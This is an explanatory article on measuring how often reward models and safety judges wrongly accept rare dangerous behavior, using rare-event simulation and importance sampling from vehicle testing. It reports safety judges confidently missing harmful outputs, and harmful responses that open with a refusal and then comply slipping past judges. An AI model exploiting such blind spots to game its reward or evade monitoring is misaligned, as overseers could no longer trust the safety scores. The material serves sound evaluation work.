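# Estimating How Often a Reward Model Mis-scores Rare Dangerous Behavior

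## Reward models and the cost of testing for rare errors

A reward model is a learned function that gives behavior a numerical score. When developers train an AI system or choose among its outputs, they use the reward model in place of human judgment or a true objective that they cannot write down. A complete episode of behavior, such as a drive by an automated car, a robot's run or a language model's response, is called a trajectory.

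For safety, the worst mistake a reward model can make is to score a dangerous trajectory as acceptable. Such errors can be very rare, and the trajectories that cause them are often hard or harmful to collect, so ordinary testing may never find one. Engineers who test aircraft systems and automated cars have the same difficulty with crashes, and their statistical methods can also estimate how often a reward model makes these errors.

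### How developers train and use a reward model

The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) defines a reward model for language models as a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Some developers train it on labels, such as a mark of correct or incorrect on each solution to a mathematics problem. Training pushes the network's prediction toward the label, as *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes. Other developers train it on comparisons, because people often find it easier to pick the better of two outputs than to grade one.

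Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, worked out the comparison method for simulated robots and Atari games. A policy, the rule by which a system chooses its actions, first produces some trajectories. Contractors then watch pairs of clips from them, each one to two seconds long, and mark the clip they prefer. The reward model assigns each clip a total score R, and the scores imply a probability for each choice:

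P(a person prefers A to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

Training adjusts the network until these probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible. Equal scores mean even odds, and a 3-point lead for A means the person picks A about 95% of the time. Since only the difference between scores matters, the method doesn't set a score at which behavior becomes acceptable. Whoever tests the reward model has to choose that threshold.

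In reinforcement learning, the reward model scores what the policy does, and an algorithm changes the policy to raise the score. The best-known early example is OpenAI's InstructGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained a language model on written demonstrations, fitted a reward model to labelers' rankings of its outputs, and then optimized the language model against that reward model. A simpler use is best-of-N sampling, in which the system generates N responses and returns the highest-scoring one. Both methods make a dangerous trajectory that scores highly more likely, though how much harm follows depends on how strong the optimization is.

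### Why the data contain so little danger

In Christiano and colleagues' method, the clips come from the current policy's behavior. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) describes a version that picks pairs of clips at random from the policy's recorded runs. Christiano and colleagues instead trained several reward models at once and chose the pairs on which the models disagreed most. This may favor unfamiliar behavior, but it cannot select behavior that the policy has never shown, and it made the results worse in some tasks.

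InstructGPT's data was skewed in the same way. The reward model's training set contained about 33,000 prompts from labelers and users of OpenAI's public test page, and most of the ranked outputs came from the models trained on demonstrations. Nearly half of the prompts asked for generated text, and about another quarter were open questions or brainstorming requests. If a dangerous behavior arises on one prompt in 100,000, a dataset of 33,000 prompts would contain about 0.33 examples of it on average.

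Deliberately collecting more examples can be dangerous, which is why nobody stages real collisions to label them. For AI agents, *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) warns that inducing many severe failures may be dangerous even during an evaluation. It also notes that ordinary data cannot always replace these examples, because forecasts from common inputs will not work when scores on those inputs carry little information about scores on rare ones.

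Rare dangerous errors also barely affect scores on most reward model benchmarks, which report ranking accuracy, the share of pairs that the model puts in the right order. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) criticizes this measure for treating every wrong ranking as equally harmful. If one test pair in 100,000 involves real danger, a reward model that gets every such pair wrong loses only 0.001 percentage points of accuracy.

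Builders of safety benchmarks get around the scarcity of dangerous cases by manufacturing them. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), a benchmark for reward models that score whole agent trajectories, takes 70% of its trajectories from natural runs and adds perturbed runs and planted errors. *RePolicy* (2026) tests safety monitors on six collections of recorded agent runs, in which the unsafe share ranges from half to all of the records. One collection holds 2,653 unsafe trajectories and no safe ones. Such collections can show that a judge overlooks some kind of danger, but not how often it will do so in use, because their builders set the proportions. *ATBench* (2026), one of the six, states that it measures the evaluators and leaves open how often deployed agents behave unsafely.

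### What plain random sampling costs

A reward model's error rate is always relative to a base distribution, which is the distribution of trajectories the tester wants the rate for. Examples are ordinary highway traffic that includes a particular car, or real users' prompts paired with a particular model's responses. The base distribution depends on the policy as well as its surroundings, so the same reward model's error rate can change when the policy changes.

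Testers of physical systems usually draw these trajectories from a simulator, a program that runs the policy in a simulated environment. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes the standard setup. A model of the environment assigns a probability p(x) to each sequence of disturbances x, such as the moves of other drivers, and the simulator computes the trajectory that results from x. For a language model, the tester can draw a prompt and generate a response without simulating any physics.

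The obvious way to estimate a rate is to draw N independent trajectories from the base distribution and count. Let p be the probability that one trajectory contains the event. Each trajectory adds 1 to the count with probability p and 0 otherwise, which has variance p(1 − p), so the observed share has variance p(1 − p)/N. The relative error e is the standard error divided by the quantity itself:

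e = √(p(1 − p)/N) / p = √((1 − p)/(Np)) ≈ 1/√(Np), and therefore N ≈ 1/(p e²)

O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, start from the result that estimating a rare event's probability p from N randomly sampled trajectories gives a relative error e of about 1/√(Np). Np is the expected number of events, so the tester needs about 1/e² events however rare they are. A relative error of 10% takes about 100 events, which at a rate of one in a million means about 100 million trajectories. Halving the relative error would take four times as many.

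Testing a reward model also takes time because someone has to determine which trajectories really were dangerous. Christiano and colleagues' contractors took three to five seconds per comparison. At four seconds each, 100 million judgments would take about 110,000 hours.

An event this rare can still matter. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) finds that harmful outputs from a "safe" language model are often rare but would still occur at the scale of deployment. An output with a one-in-a-million chance would occur, on average, a thousand times in a billion responses.

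Often the tester sees no events. If the true rate is p, the chance of n clean trajectories in a row is (1 − p)^n. This equals 5% when n ≈ 3/p, so n clean trajectories give 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n. Ten thousand clean trajectories therefore rule out rates above roughly 3 in 10,000 at that confidence level. They are almost no evidence against a rate of one in a million, since at that rate a test of 10,000 comes out clean 99% of the time. The bound also no longer holds if the policy or its surroundings change.

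In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated humanoid for 300,000 episodes to stay standing, after which it fell about once in 110,000 episodes. By the 3/p rule, a tester must run about 330,000 episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing even one fall, which is more than training used.

### The same problem in miles

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research institute RAND, calculated how far automated cars would have to drive to show that they are safe. The benchmark was the 2013 rate for human drivers in the United States, 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles.

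| What the test must show, at 95% confidence | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, if the test contains no such event | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| Rate 20% lower than the human one (with 80% power) | 11 billion | 161 million |

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles and about 400 years to cover the 8.8 billion. Showing a 5% reduction in the death rate would take 215 billion miles. The 8.8 billion figure follows from the same sampling formula. A 95% interval of plus or minus 20% corresponds to a relative error of about 10%, which requires observing 96 deaths, and at the human rate that many deaths occur in 8.8 billion miles.

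A contributor to a mailing list for safety engineers objected, in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), that this treats a car's mileage as the only thing known about it. Makers take many precautions before a car reaches the road, and miles without failures should add to the confidence those precautions justify. The objection is fair but changes little, since the same contributor concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove and that the final confidence depends heavily on the initial confidence.

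Ten years later, the robotaxi company Waymo has driven nearly the smallest of the distances for deaths. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, with 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than its benchmark for human drivers in the same areas. The difference is statistically significant at this mileage because serious injuries are more common than deaths and because the gap is so large. Waymo says it has not yet driven enough miles to establish a difference in deaths alone. It also gathered these miles in service, whereas Kalra and Paddock asked what could be demonstrated before release.

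They concluded that developers would need other methods, including simulation and accelerated testing. O'Kelly and colleagues cited the RAND estimate to support their case, and built a highway simulator with models of human drivers learned from traffic recordings. A simulator makes each trajectory faster, cheaper and safer to run, but testers still need 1/(p e²) trajectories as long as dangerous ones occur at their natural frequency.

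### Sampling danger on purpose

In rare-event simulation, the tester makes dangerous situations common in the simulator, counts the errors, and then corrects the count for the increased frequency of those situations.

Suppose that dense fog occurs on one drive in 10,000, that a reward model makes scoring errors only in fog, and that the tester puts fog into half of all simulated drives. Fog is then 5,000 times as common in the simulation as in reality, so each error found in fog is multiplied by 1/5,000, a correction factor called the importance weight. If 1,000 simulated drives contain 50 errors, the estimated error rate is 50/1,000 × 1/5,000, or one in 100,000. Plain sampling would need about five million drives for the same precision. The smaller sample is enough only if errors really are confined to fog. Errors on clear days could be too rare to show up in the other 500 drives and still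 be more common overall than the errors in fog.

### Finding a failure is not measuring a rate

Corso and colleagues formally define three goals of work on rare failures. Falsification means searching for any disturbance sequence x that makes the system fail. Most-likely failure analysis means searching for the failing x with the highest probability p(x). Failure probability estimation means calculating the total probability of all failing sequences. For a reward model, a failure is a dangerous trajectory that receives an acceptable score.

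The most likely failure can account for only a small share of the total failure rate. For example, if one failing sequence has a probability of one in a million and 10,000 others each have a probability of one in 100 million, a search for the most likely failure returns the first. That sequence accounts for about 1% of the total, so repairing it barely changes the failure rate.

Finding a single failure and estimating a failure rate also call for different sampling. Uesato and colleagues note that the quickest way to find one failure is to run the agent repeatedly from the starting condition where it is most likely to fail. This is useless for estimating a rate, which requires runs from every condition that contributes to it. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) similarly notes that, in practice, falsification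 methods tend to converge on one failure and leave the rest of the space unexplored. A tester who sets out to estimate the probability, however, finds failures in the process and can then pick out the most likely one, as *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) points out.

A developer who wants examples to add to a reward model's training data often needs only a search. Mistaking that search for an estimate of the error rate does the most harm when it finds nothing. The 3/n bound holds only for independent draws from the base distribution, which a search algorithm does not make, so it cannot be applied to 10,000 failed search attempts as if they were 10,000 clean trajectories.

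## What counts as a dangerous scoring error and which rate to estimate

Before estimating a rate, a tester has to fix the event to count. For a reward model, the event is a scoring error: a trajectory is dangerous by the reference label, and yet the reward model scores it as acceptable. The reference label is the verdict that the tester takes as true, whether it comes from a collision test, a person or a stronger judge. Write D(τ) = 1 if the reference label for trajectory τ is "dangerous", R(τ) for the reward model's score and c for the acceptance threshold. Then:

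scoring error: D(τ) = 1 and R(τ) ≥ c

The threshold c should come from how developers use the score. If they keep only trajectories above some cutoff, that cutoff is c. In *VLAW* (2026), a method for training robots, a vision-language model judges whether each run succeeded. Its yes-or-no answers let through too many failures, so the developers accept a run only when the model's probability of "yes" exceeds 0.8.

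Some training methods use the score directly and have no cutoff. A tester can then set one using the scores of good behavior. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) does this in a benchmark of 27 evaluators, measuring how often a failed run scores at least as high as the median completed run of the same task. Raising the cutoff c removes scoring errors but also rejects more good behavior, so an error rate means little without its cutoff.

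### Other failures that do not count

A car that crashes has failed, but if the reward model gives the crash a low score, there is no scoring error. Training on that score would push the policy away from crashing.

Nearly all published work on rare events counts failures of the policy or system. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) searches for near mid-air collisions between simulated aircraft that use a prototype collision-avoidance system. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022) estimates how often a policy fails. For language models, *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) estimates how often a model gives a harmful response to a fixed prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* does the same and treats a harm classifier's output as ground truth.

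Two studies come closer to testing a learned judge. *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (2022) applies importance sampling to a model of perception errors, but it counts safety violations by the whole system. *SCARCE* (2026) uses the internal states of a safety classifier to estimate how often users get a chatbot to break its safety policy, but does not estimate how often the classifier is wrong.

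No published study appears to have used the rare-event methods from vehicle testing to estimate how often a reward model makes scoring errors, so applying them here is an extrapolation. The sampling methods can stay the same, but the event being counted has to change. Each simulated trajectory needs a reference label and a reward model score, and it counts as a dangerous scoring error only if the label is "dangerous" and the score is acceptable.

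Ranking mistakes also differ from scoring errors. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, compared three reward models for robots with human evaluators who had watched real runs. The models ordered 72–77% of pairs correctly on pick-and-place tasks but only 52–62% on tool-use tasks, where guessing would get 50%. These figures include pairs in which both runs are harmless. A video of the researchers' own robot shows something closer to a scoring error. The robot was told to lift a lid and set it down without hitting a bowl. It knocked the lid into the bowl, yet all three models gave high rewards.

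Even a clear error in scoring a single run may not be dangerous. *RoboReward* (2026) describes two such errors by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model for robotics. It gave 2 points out of 5 to a robot that had opened a drawer as instructed, and full marks to a run that ended with a toy monkey held above a towel instead of placed on it. The second error could teach a robot the wrong behavior, but failing to put a toy on a towel doesn't endanger anyone.

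Average error is also a poor guide. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) reports that a policy trained on a reward model with very low test error still performed poorly by the true reward. Conversely, if every score is 10 points too high, the average error is large, but raising the threshold by 10 points removes its effect on what the reward model accepts.

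### The braking example

In a simple example with one variable, an automated car follows another car, and x measures how hard the car ahead brakes. On a standardized scale, x has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The outcome is dangerous whenever x is 4 or more.

The reward model's training data contained nothing beyond 4.5. It correctly accepts the safe outcomes below 4 and correctly rejects the dangerous ones from 4 up to 4.5. From 4.5 upward it wrongly accepts every outcome. The normal distribution gives the two probabilities:

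P(dangerous) = P(x ≥ 4) = 3.17 × 10⁻⁵, or about one in 32,000

P(scoring error) = P(x ≥ 4.5) = 3.40 × 10⁻⁶, or about one in 294,000

This reward model scores more than 99.999% of trajectories correctly. Estimating its error rate p to a relative error e by random sampling takes N ≈ 1/(p e²) trajectories, which is about 29 million for a relative error of 10%.

### Three rates for three decisions

The joint error rate is the probability that a trajectory drawn from the base distribution is a scoring error. The conditional miss rate is the share of dangerous trajectories that the reward model accepts. A simple product connects them:

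P(D = 1 and R ≥ c) = P(D = 1) × P(R ≥ c | D = 1)

In the braking example, the joint rate is 3.17 × 10⁻⁵ × 10.7% = 3.40 × 10⁻⁶. Both rates are for the policy that generated the trajectories. A tester may also want the joint rate for another policy.

| Rate | Braking example | Decision it informs |
|---|---|---|
| Joint error rate | 3.4 per million trajectories | Whether too much danger gets past the reward model in current use |
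| Conditional miss rate | 10.7% of dangerous trajectories | Which reward model to choose, or whether to retrain one |
| Joint error rate under another policy | 233 per million, if the new policy raises the mean of x to 1 | Whether to train or select that policy with this reward model |

At this joint error rate, a fleet with a million such braking events a day would produce about 3.4 accepted dangerous outcomes a day. But the joint rate does not measure how good the reward model is. A reward model that accepted everything would still have a joint rate of only one in 32,000, because the policy is rarely dangerous.

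The conditional miss rate removes that advantage, and measuring it requires only dangerous trajectories. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) calculates sample sizes for a scanner that looks for rule violations in records of AI agents. With 100 known violations, a tester can measure the share that the scanner catches to within about 10 percentage points, even if it catches only half. Finding 100 violations may be the hard part when they are rare. In the braking example, estimating the conditional miss rate with a relative error of 10% takes about 830 dangerous trajectories, and finding that many by random sampling would take about 26 million trajectories.

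A collection of dangerous cases can replace random sampling only if the cases appear in the proportions in which they actually occur. Most dangerous values of x lie just above 4, where the reward model works. If a tester spread the cases evenly between 4 and 6, the measured miss rate would be 75%. The same caution applies to the results of Liang and colleagues, who selected failed runs that look like successes, such as wiping with an empty gripper. Three evaluators scored at least half of these runs as highly as a typical completed run. That fraction is close to a conditional miss rate, but it covers failures in general, not just dangerous ones, and it depends on the mix of runs the researchers chose. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) reports the complement of the miss rate, which is the share of unsafe states that a reward model trained on synthesized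 trajectories correctly classifies as unsafe.

Both rates can change with the policy, even if the reward model stays the same. Suppose a new policy makes other drivers brake harder by cutting in front of them, which moves the mean of x from 0 to 1. The joint error rate then rises 68-fold, from 3.4 to 233 per million. The conditional miss rate also rises, from 10.7% to 17.2%, because a larger share of the dangerous outcomes now lies beyond 4.5.

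### Confident misses by a safety judge

*Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) measured both rates for a judge used as a reward model. The judge, TypeSafe's commercial product Jev, takes a prompt and a response and returns the probability that the response is harmful. Developers can save money by sending only such a judge's uncertain verdicts to a stronger judge, but harmful responses that the cheaper judge confidently passes then get no second check.

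Before the test, the researchers set the confidence threshold at 0.93, the lowest value at which Jev's confident verdicts were at least 95% accurate on 100 calibration items. Jev therefore passes a response without a second check when it estimates the probability of harm to be below 7%.

They then ran Jev on 1,609 other responses from WildGuardTest, a collection with human labels. Jev confidently passed 30 of the 267 harmful responses, or 11.2%. Given statistical uncertainty alone, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 16%. Jev confidently flagged none of the 1,342 harmless responses, but by the 3/n rule, that only puts the rate of such false alarms below about 1 in 450.

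The 11.2% is a conditional miss rate for the mix of harm in WildGuardTest. To turn it into a joint rate, a developer would need to know how often responses are harmful in deployment. If one response in 10,000 were harmful and the mix of harm were the same, Jev would confidently pass about 11 harmful responses per million. Raising the threshold to 0.99 cuts the miss rate to 1.9%, but it increases the share of all responses sent to the stronger judge from 19% to 63%.

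Changing the judge did not remove the weakness. Lee and colleagues rescored all 4,324 of their test items with a newer version of Jev, which had 29 confident misses on WildGuardTest and again no confident false alarms. Two open safety classifiers did about as badly when they sent on the same share of verdicts, with 29 confident misses for Llama-Guard-3 and 33 for WildGuard. Llama-Guard-3 also missed 15 of the 30 responses that Jev had missed, compared with about three expected if the two judges' errors were independent.

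The researchers next trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, using Jev's probability as the reward for responses to harmful prompts. A separate judge, Qwen3Guard, supplied the reference labels. In one Llama run, 10.3% of these responses were harmful early in training and 3.0% were harmful later. The conditional miss rate rose from 14.3% to 18.1%, while the joint error rate fell from 1.48% to 0.54%. The joint rate fell in all 11 runs with this reward, significantly in seven, and the conditional miss rate rose in most of them.

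Training removed the harm that Jev catches faster than the harm it misses, so Jev missed a larger share of a shrinking total. A developer who looked only at the conditional miss rate might wrongly conclude that the policy was learning to exploit Jev's errors.

The result changed when the researchers turned Jev's probability into a pass or fail. In the two Llama runs with this reward, the joint error rate rose from 2.4% to 3.9% and from 2.0% to 3.7%. The same models looked safer on HarmBench, a standard test of resistance to harmful requests, where attacks succeeded about 17% of the time, down from 29% before training. Both sets of runs used the same judge, so testing it on fixed responses could not have revealed the difference.

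### Where reference labels come from and what their errors do

All these rates depend on the reference labels. A collision test in a simulator is the simplest source of labels, because the simulator records the position of every car. But this kind of test covers only dangers that someone can write down as a rule. A human or another model has to judge the others.

Human annotators make mistakes and disagree. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes how some annotators, when ranking responses to users asking about self-harm, favored those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users outside the US. In a human audit by Lee and colleagues, the two annotators had a Cohen's kappa of 0.21, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

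Models are cheaper, but their accuracy varies widely. Mu and colleagues tested graders of four sizes on narrow questions, such as whether a response contains an apology. Average accuracy ranged from 44% for the smallest to 94% for the largest. Even 94% accuracy would be far too low for counting rare events if the false alarm rate were anywhere near the 6% error rate.

In the braking example, suppose a judge wrongly calls 1 in 10,000 ordinary trajectories dangerous. The reward model rightly accepts those trajectories, so each false alarm counts as a scoring error. A sample of 29 million trajectories would contain about 100 true scoring errors and 2,900 false ones. The measured joint error rate would be 103 per million instead of 3.4, and the conditional miss rate would be 79% instead of 10.7%. Importance sampling can make these estimates even less accurate if a false label falls on a trajectory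 with a large weight.

Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, deal with the same problem at Pinterest, where they estimate the share of views that go to content that breaks the rules. Let θ be the true rate, r the share of real violations that the labeling model catches, and f the share of ordinary items that it wrongly flags. Then:

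measured rate = rθ + f(1 − θ)

If θ and f are both 0.1%, about half of all flagged items are false alarms. Missed violations distort the estimate much less. A labeling model that catches 90% of violations lowers the estimate by 10%, however rare violations are. Pinterest's team therefore tunes its prompts mainly to avoid false alarms.

Solving the equation for θ gives a standard correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

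θ = (measured rate − f) / (r − f)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) presents this correction for language models used as judges, with r and f estimated from a calibration set. The correction is often impractical for very rare events. In the braking example, the tester would have to subtract 100 per million from 103.4 per million. Getting the remainder right to within 10% would require knowing f to within about 0.3%, which would take roughly 870 million correctly labeled ordinary trajectories. The correction also fails when a judge flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports a batch of conversations with AI agents in which the judge found no defects and human reviewers confirmed 23, but the corrected estimate was still zero or less.

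Reviewing only the flagged cases usually takes less work. In the braking example, people would need to check about 3,000 apparent scoring errors instead of 29 million trajectories. Dobi and colleagues have experts review the most influential flagged items before accepting a sudden rise as real. Review can change an estimate substantially. The audit by Lee and colleagues included 60 responses from late in training that Jev had confidently passed and Qwen3Guard had flagged. Only 13.3% were harmful by the final human label, so the reference judges had overstated the level of confident misses seven- to ninefold. This correction is uncertain, because a third of the 60 were judged harmful by at least one annotator.

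Reviewing flagged cases cannot recover dangerous trajectories that the judge never flagged. These misses look fairly harmless under Pinterest's formula, which assumes that the judge is equally good at catching all violations. But a judge that shares the reward model's weaknesses will miss the scoring errors in particular. In the same audit, people found 10 harmful responses that Jev had confidently passed. GPT-4o-mini, the stronger judge that Lee and colleagues used for uncertain cases, caught none of them, and two frontier models caught one each. A tester who used either frontier model's verdicts as reference labels would have missed nine of the ten scoring errors in this small sample.

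The choice of reference judge can also affect whether a reward model appears to be getting worse. When WildGuard supplied the reward in place of Jev, the joint error rate barely changed under Qwen3Guard's labels. In one run, it rose from 0.95% to 2.01% under gpt-oss-120b's labels. Most of the responses behind the rise opened with a refusal and then supplied what the user had asked for. Qwen3Guard labeled only 18 of 310 such responses unsafe. Lee and colleagues recommend tracking both rates under two reference judges and having people audit the remaining harm.

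## Importance sampling

In the fog example, every foggy drive had the same importance weight. In most tests the weight varies between trajectories, and the tester has to choose the proposal distribution, from which the simulated trajectories are drawn. Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, a lecture on the method, notes that importance sampling can make an intractable problem easy but can also give an estimate with infinite variance. Which of these happens depends on the proposal distribution.

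### The estimator

Write b(τ) for the probability of trajectory τ under the base distribution and q(τ) for its probability under the proposal. Let I(τ) = 1 if τ is a scoring error and 0 otherwise. The tester draws N trajectories from the proposal and averages the weighted errors:

estimate of p = (1/N) × Σ w(τᵢ) I(τᵢ), where w(τ) = b(τ)/q(τ)

This estimate is unbiased, which means that its average over many repetitions of the test equals the true joint error rate p. To prove it, take a single draw. The proposal produces τ with probability q(τ), so the average value of w(τ)I(τ) is:

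Σ q(τ) × (b(τ)/q(τ)) × I(τ) = Σ b(τ) I(τ) = p

Here the sums run over all possible trajectories. For continuous quantities, b and q are densities and integrals replace the sums.

The cancellation works only if q(τ) is above zero for every scoring error that can occur under the base distribution, which is called the support condition. If the proposal can never produce some of these errors, the estimate is too low on average by their total base probability. The proposal can leave out all other trajectories without biasing the estimate, including dangerous ones that the reward model rejects.

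The number of samples depends on the second moment M, which is the average of (w(τ)I(τ))² under the proposal. The estimate has variance (M − p²)/N, so a relative error of e requires:

N = (M/p² − 1)/e²

Under plain random sampling, every weight is 1 and M equals p, so N ≈ 1/(p e²). In a real test M is unknown, so the tester calculates the standard error from the spread of the weighted values. This method fails when the sample contains no errors, because the estimate and its standard error are then both zero. *Active Risk Estimation* (Sawade, Landwehr and colleagues, 2010) describes the same problem with small test sets, where the confidence interval shrinks to a single point.

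### The ideal proposal

One proposal has no variance at all. It produces only scoring errors, in the proportions in which they naturally occur:

q*(τ) = b(τ) I(τ) / p

Every draw is then an error with weight b(τ)/q*(τ) = p, so a single sample gives the exact answer. But the tester would have to know p already to use this proposal. Llorente and Martino (2025) point out in *Optimality in importance sampling* that the numerator of q*(τ), b(τ)I(τ), is still useful. A tester can calculate it for any one trajectory by running and labeling that trajectory, and some methods use these values to move a proposal closer to the ideal over several rounds.

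### The braking example with 510 samples

In the braking example, the reward model makes scoring errors whenever x is 4.5 or more. Suppose the tester uses a normal proposal that keeps the standard deviation at 1 but moves the mean from 0 to 4.5. Half of all samples are then scoring errors, compared with one in 294,000 under the base distribution. Dividing one density by the other gives the weight:

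w(x) = exp(−x²/2) / exp(−(x − 4.5)²/2) = exp(10.125 − 4.5x)

An error at x = 4.5 has a weight of 4.0 × 10⁻⁵, while one at 5.5 has a weight of 4.5 × 10⁻⁷. Samples below 4.5 count as zero.

Averaging w² under the proposal is the same as averaging w under the base distribution, which gives the second moment in closed form. With z a standard normal variable:

M = exp(20.25) × P(z ≥ 9) = 7.03 × 10⁻¹¹

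The squared error rate p² is 1.15 × 10⁻¹¹, so M is about 6.1 times p². A relative error of 10% therefore takes (6.1 − 1)/0.01, or about 510 samples, compared with 29 million for plain random sampling.

The tester would not normally know that the errors begin at 4.5, but the proposal does not have to be centered exactly there. Centering it at 4, where the collisions begin, raises the number of samples to about 630, and centering it at 3 raises it to about 2,100.

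A poor choice of sampling distribution does more harm when a problem has more variables. Owen estimated the probability that a ten-task software project, which takes about 18 days on average, would take more than 70. He first quadrupled the average length of every task. Long projects became common, but one of the 10,000 samples carried 43% of the total weight. He then quadrupled only the four tasks on the critical path, the chain of tasks that determines when the project can finish. With 200,000 samples, this gave a probability of 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ with a relative error of about 1%, and about 1,200 times less variance than random sampling. For a reward model, this suggests changing the frequency of only the disturbances that lead to scoring errors.

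### Estimating the conditional miss rate

The conditional miss rate is the joint error rate divided by the probability of danger. The same weighted sample can estimate both:

estimate of the conditional miss rate = Σ w(τᵢ) I(τᵢ) / Σ w(τᵢ) D(τᵢ)

D(τ) is 1 for a dangerous trajectory, as before. Any constant factor in the weights cancels, so the tester needs to know the weights only up to a constant factor. The ratio is slightly biased, but Sawade and colleagues show that the bias of such ratios shrinks in proportion to 1/N, faster than the standard error, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so the bias hardly matters in a large sample.

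The support condition is stricter for the ratio because the proposal must be able to reach every dangerous trajectory. The ideal proposal for the joint error rate samples only scoring errors, so using it here would always give an estimated miss rate of 100%.

No proposal removes all the variance from this ratio. The best one draws accepted and rejected dangerous trajectories equally often, which follows from a result Owen gives for rare events. In the braking example, even that proposal would need about 320 samples for a relative error of 10%. The normal proposal centered at 4.5 needs about 1,070, and random sampling needs 26 million.

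### When the starting condition does not settle the outcome

In the braking example, x alone decides whether a scoring error occurs. In many tests the tester can choose only the starting condition, such as a road layout or a prompt, and chance decides the rest. Uesato and colleagues worked out the best proposal for this case. Let f(x) be the probability that a run from starting condition x ends in failure. The second moment is then:

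M = Σ b(x)² f(x) / q(x)

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, M is at least (Σ b(x)√f(x))², with equality when q(x) is proportional to b(x)√f(x). The best proposal therefore weights b(x) by the square root of the failure probability rather than the failure probability itself.

For example, suppose that one starting condition in 10,000 always leads to failure, one in 100 leads to failure 1% of the time, and the rest are safe. The two risky groups contribute equally to the failure rate of 2 in 10,000. Sampling in proportion to b(x)f(x) splits the runs evenly between them, and reaching a relative error of 10% takes about 4,950 runs. Sampling in proportion to b(x)√f(x) puts 91% of the runs in the second group, and about 2,930 runs are enough. The first group needs few runs because its runs always fail.

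Llorente and Martino give a more general rule that also covers graded outcomes, such as the severity of a crash. If the outcome from x has mean m(x) and variance s²(x), the best proposal is proportional to b(x)√(m(x)² + s²(x)). For a yes-or-no outcome, m is f and s² is f(1 − f), so m² + s² is f and the best proposal is again proportional to b(x)√f(x).

To sample from this proposal, Uesato and colleagues use rejection sampling:

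1. Draw a starting condition x from the base distribution.
2. Keep it with probability √f(x). Otherwise, discard it and draw again.
3. Run the agent from the starting condition kept, and record whether it fails.
4. Give each failure the weight Z/√f(x), where Z is the average of √f over a large separate sample of starting conditions.

Discarding a starting condition takes almost no compute, because the compute-heavy step is running the agent. The method also allows a power of f other than one half. A higher power may work better if the estimate of f is too high, and a lower one if it is too low.

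### Learning where failures occur from weaker agents

The true f is unknown, and the final agent fails too rarely to provide enough data to learn it. Uesato and colleagues therefore trained a neural network on failures from earlier in training, when the agent was weaker. The network predicts the probability of failure from the starting condition, the stage of training and the amount of random noise in the agent's actions. The data already existed, so the method needed no extra episodes.

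The method assumes that weak and strong agents fail in related ways. In the simplest case, f is the product of the difficulty of the starting condition and the weakness of the agent. If the earlier agents fail 100 times as often as the final agent, learning the difficulty takes about one hundredth as many episodes. An error in the network's estimate of the final agent's weakness doesn't change the proposal, because it only multiplies f by a constant.

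The researchers tested the method on the simulated humanoid from the first section and on a car in a racing simulator. The starting condition was a standing pose for the humanoid and the shape of the track for the car. The humanoid failed if it fell over, and the car failed if it hit a wall. They compared the method with random sampling at finding one failure and at estimating the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence.

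| Task | Random sampling | Guided by f | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find one driving failure (median agent) | 1,000 episodes | 5 episodes | 198-fold |
| Find one humanoid failure (median agent) | 110,000 episodes | 33 episodes | 3,100-fold |
| Estimate the driving failure rate | 11,000 episodes | 750 episodes | 14-fold |
| Estimate the humanoid failure rate | 510,000 episodes | 15,000 episodes | 34-fold |

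The search for a single failure used f differently. It drew 1,000 starting conditions for the car or 10,000 for the humanoid, and ran the agent only from the one with the highest predicted risk. Finding a humanoid failure took about 6 minutes instead of 77 hours. Including the 70 minutes spent training the network, the search was 61 times faster.

The savings are much smaller for estimating a rate, because the sample must include every kind of failure that matters. The accurate estimates suggest that f had not overlooked any important kind. The researchers could confirm this only because they had measured the true rates with 5 million driving episodes and 20 million humanoid episodes, which a tester with a limited budget could not do.

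Rerunning the starting conditions that had caused failures in training worked less well, taking about 10,000 episodes to find a failure in the median humanoid agent. For one of the five agents, none of the old failures recurred. An agent can learn to handle the cases it has failed on and still fail on similar ones, so a predictor that generalizes is more useful than a list of past failures.

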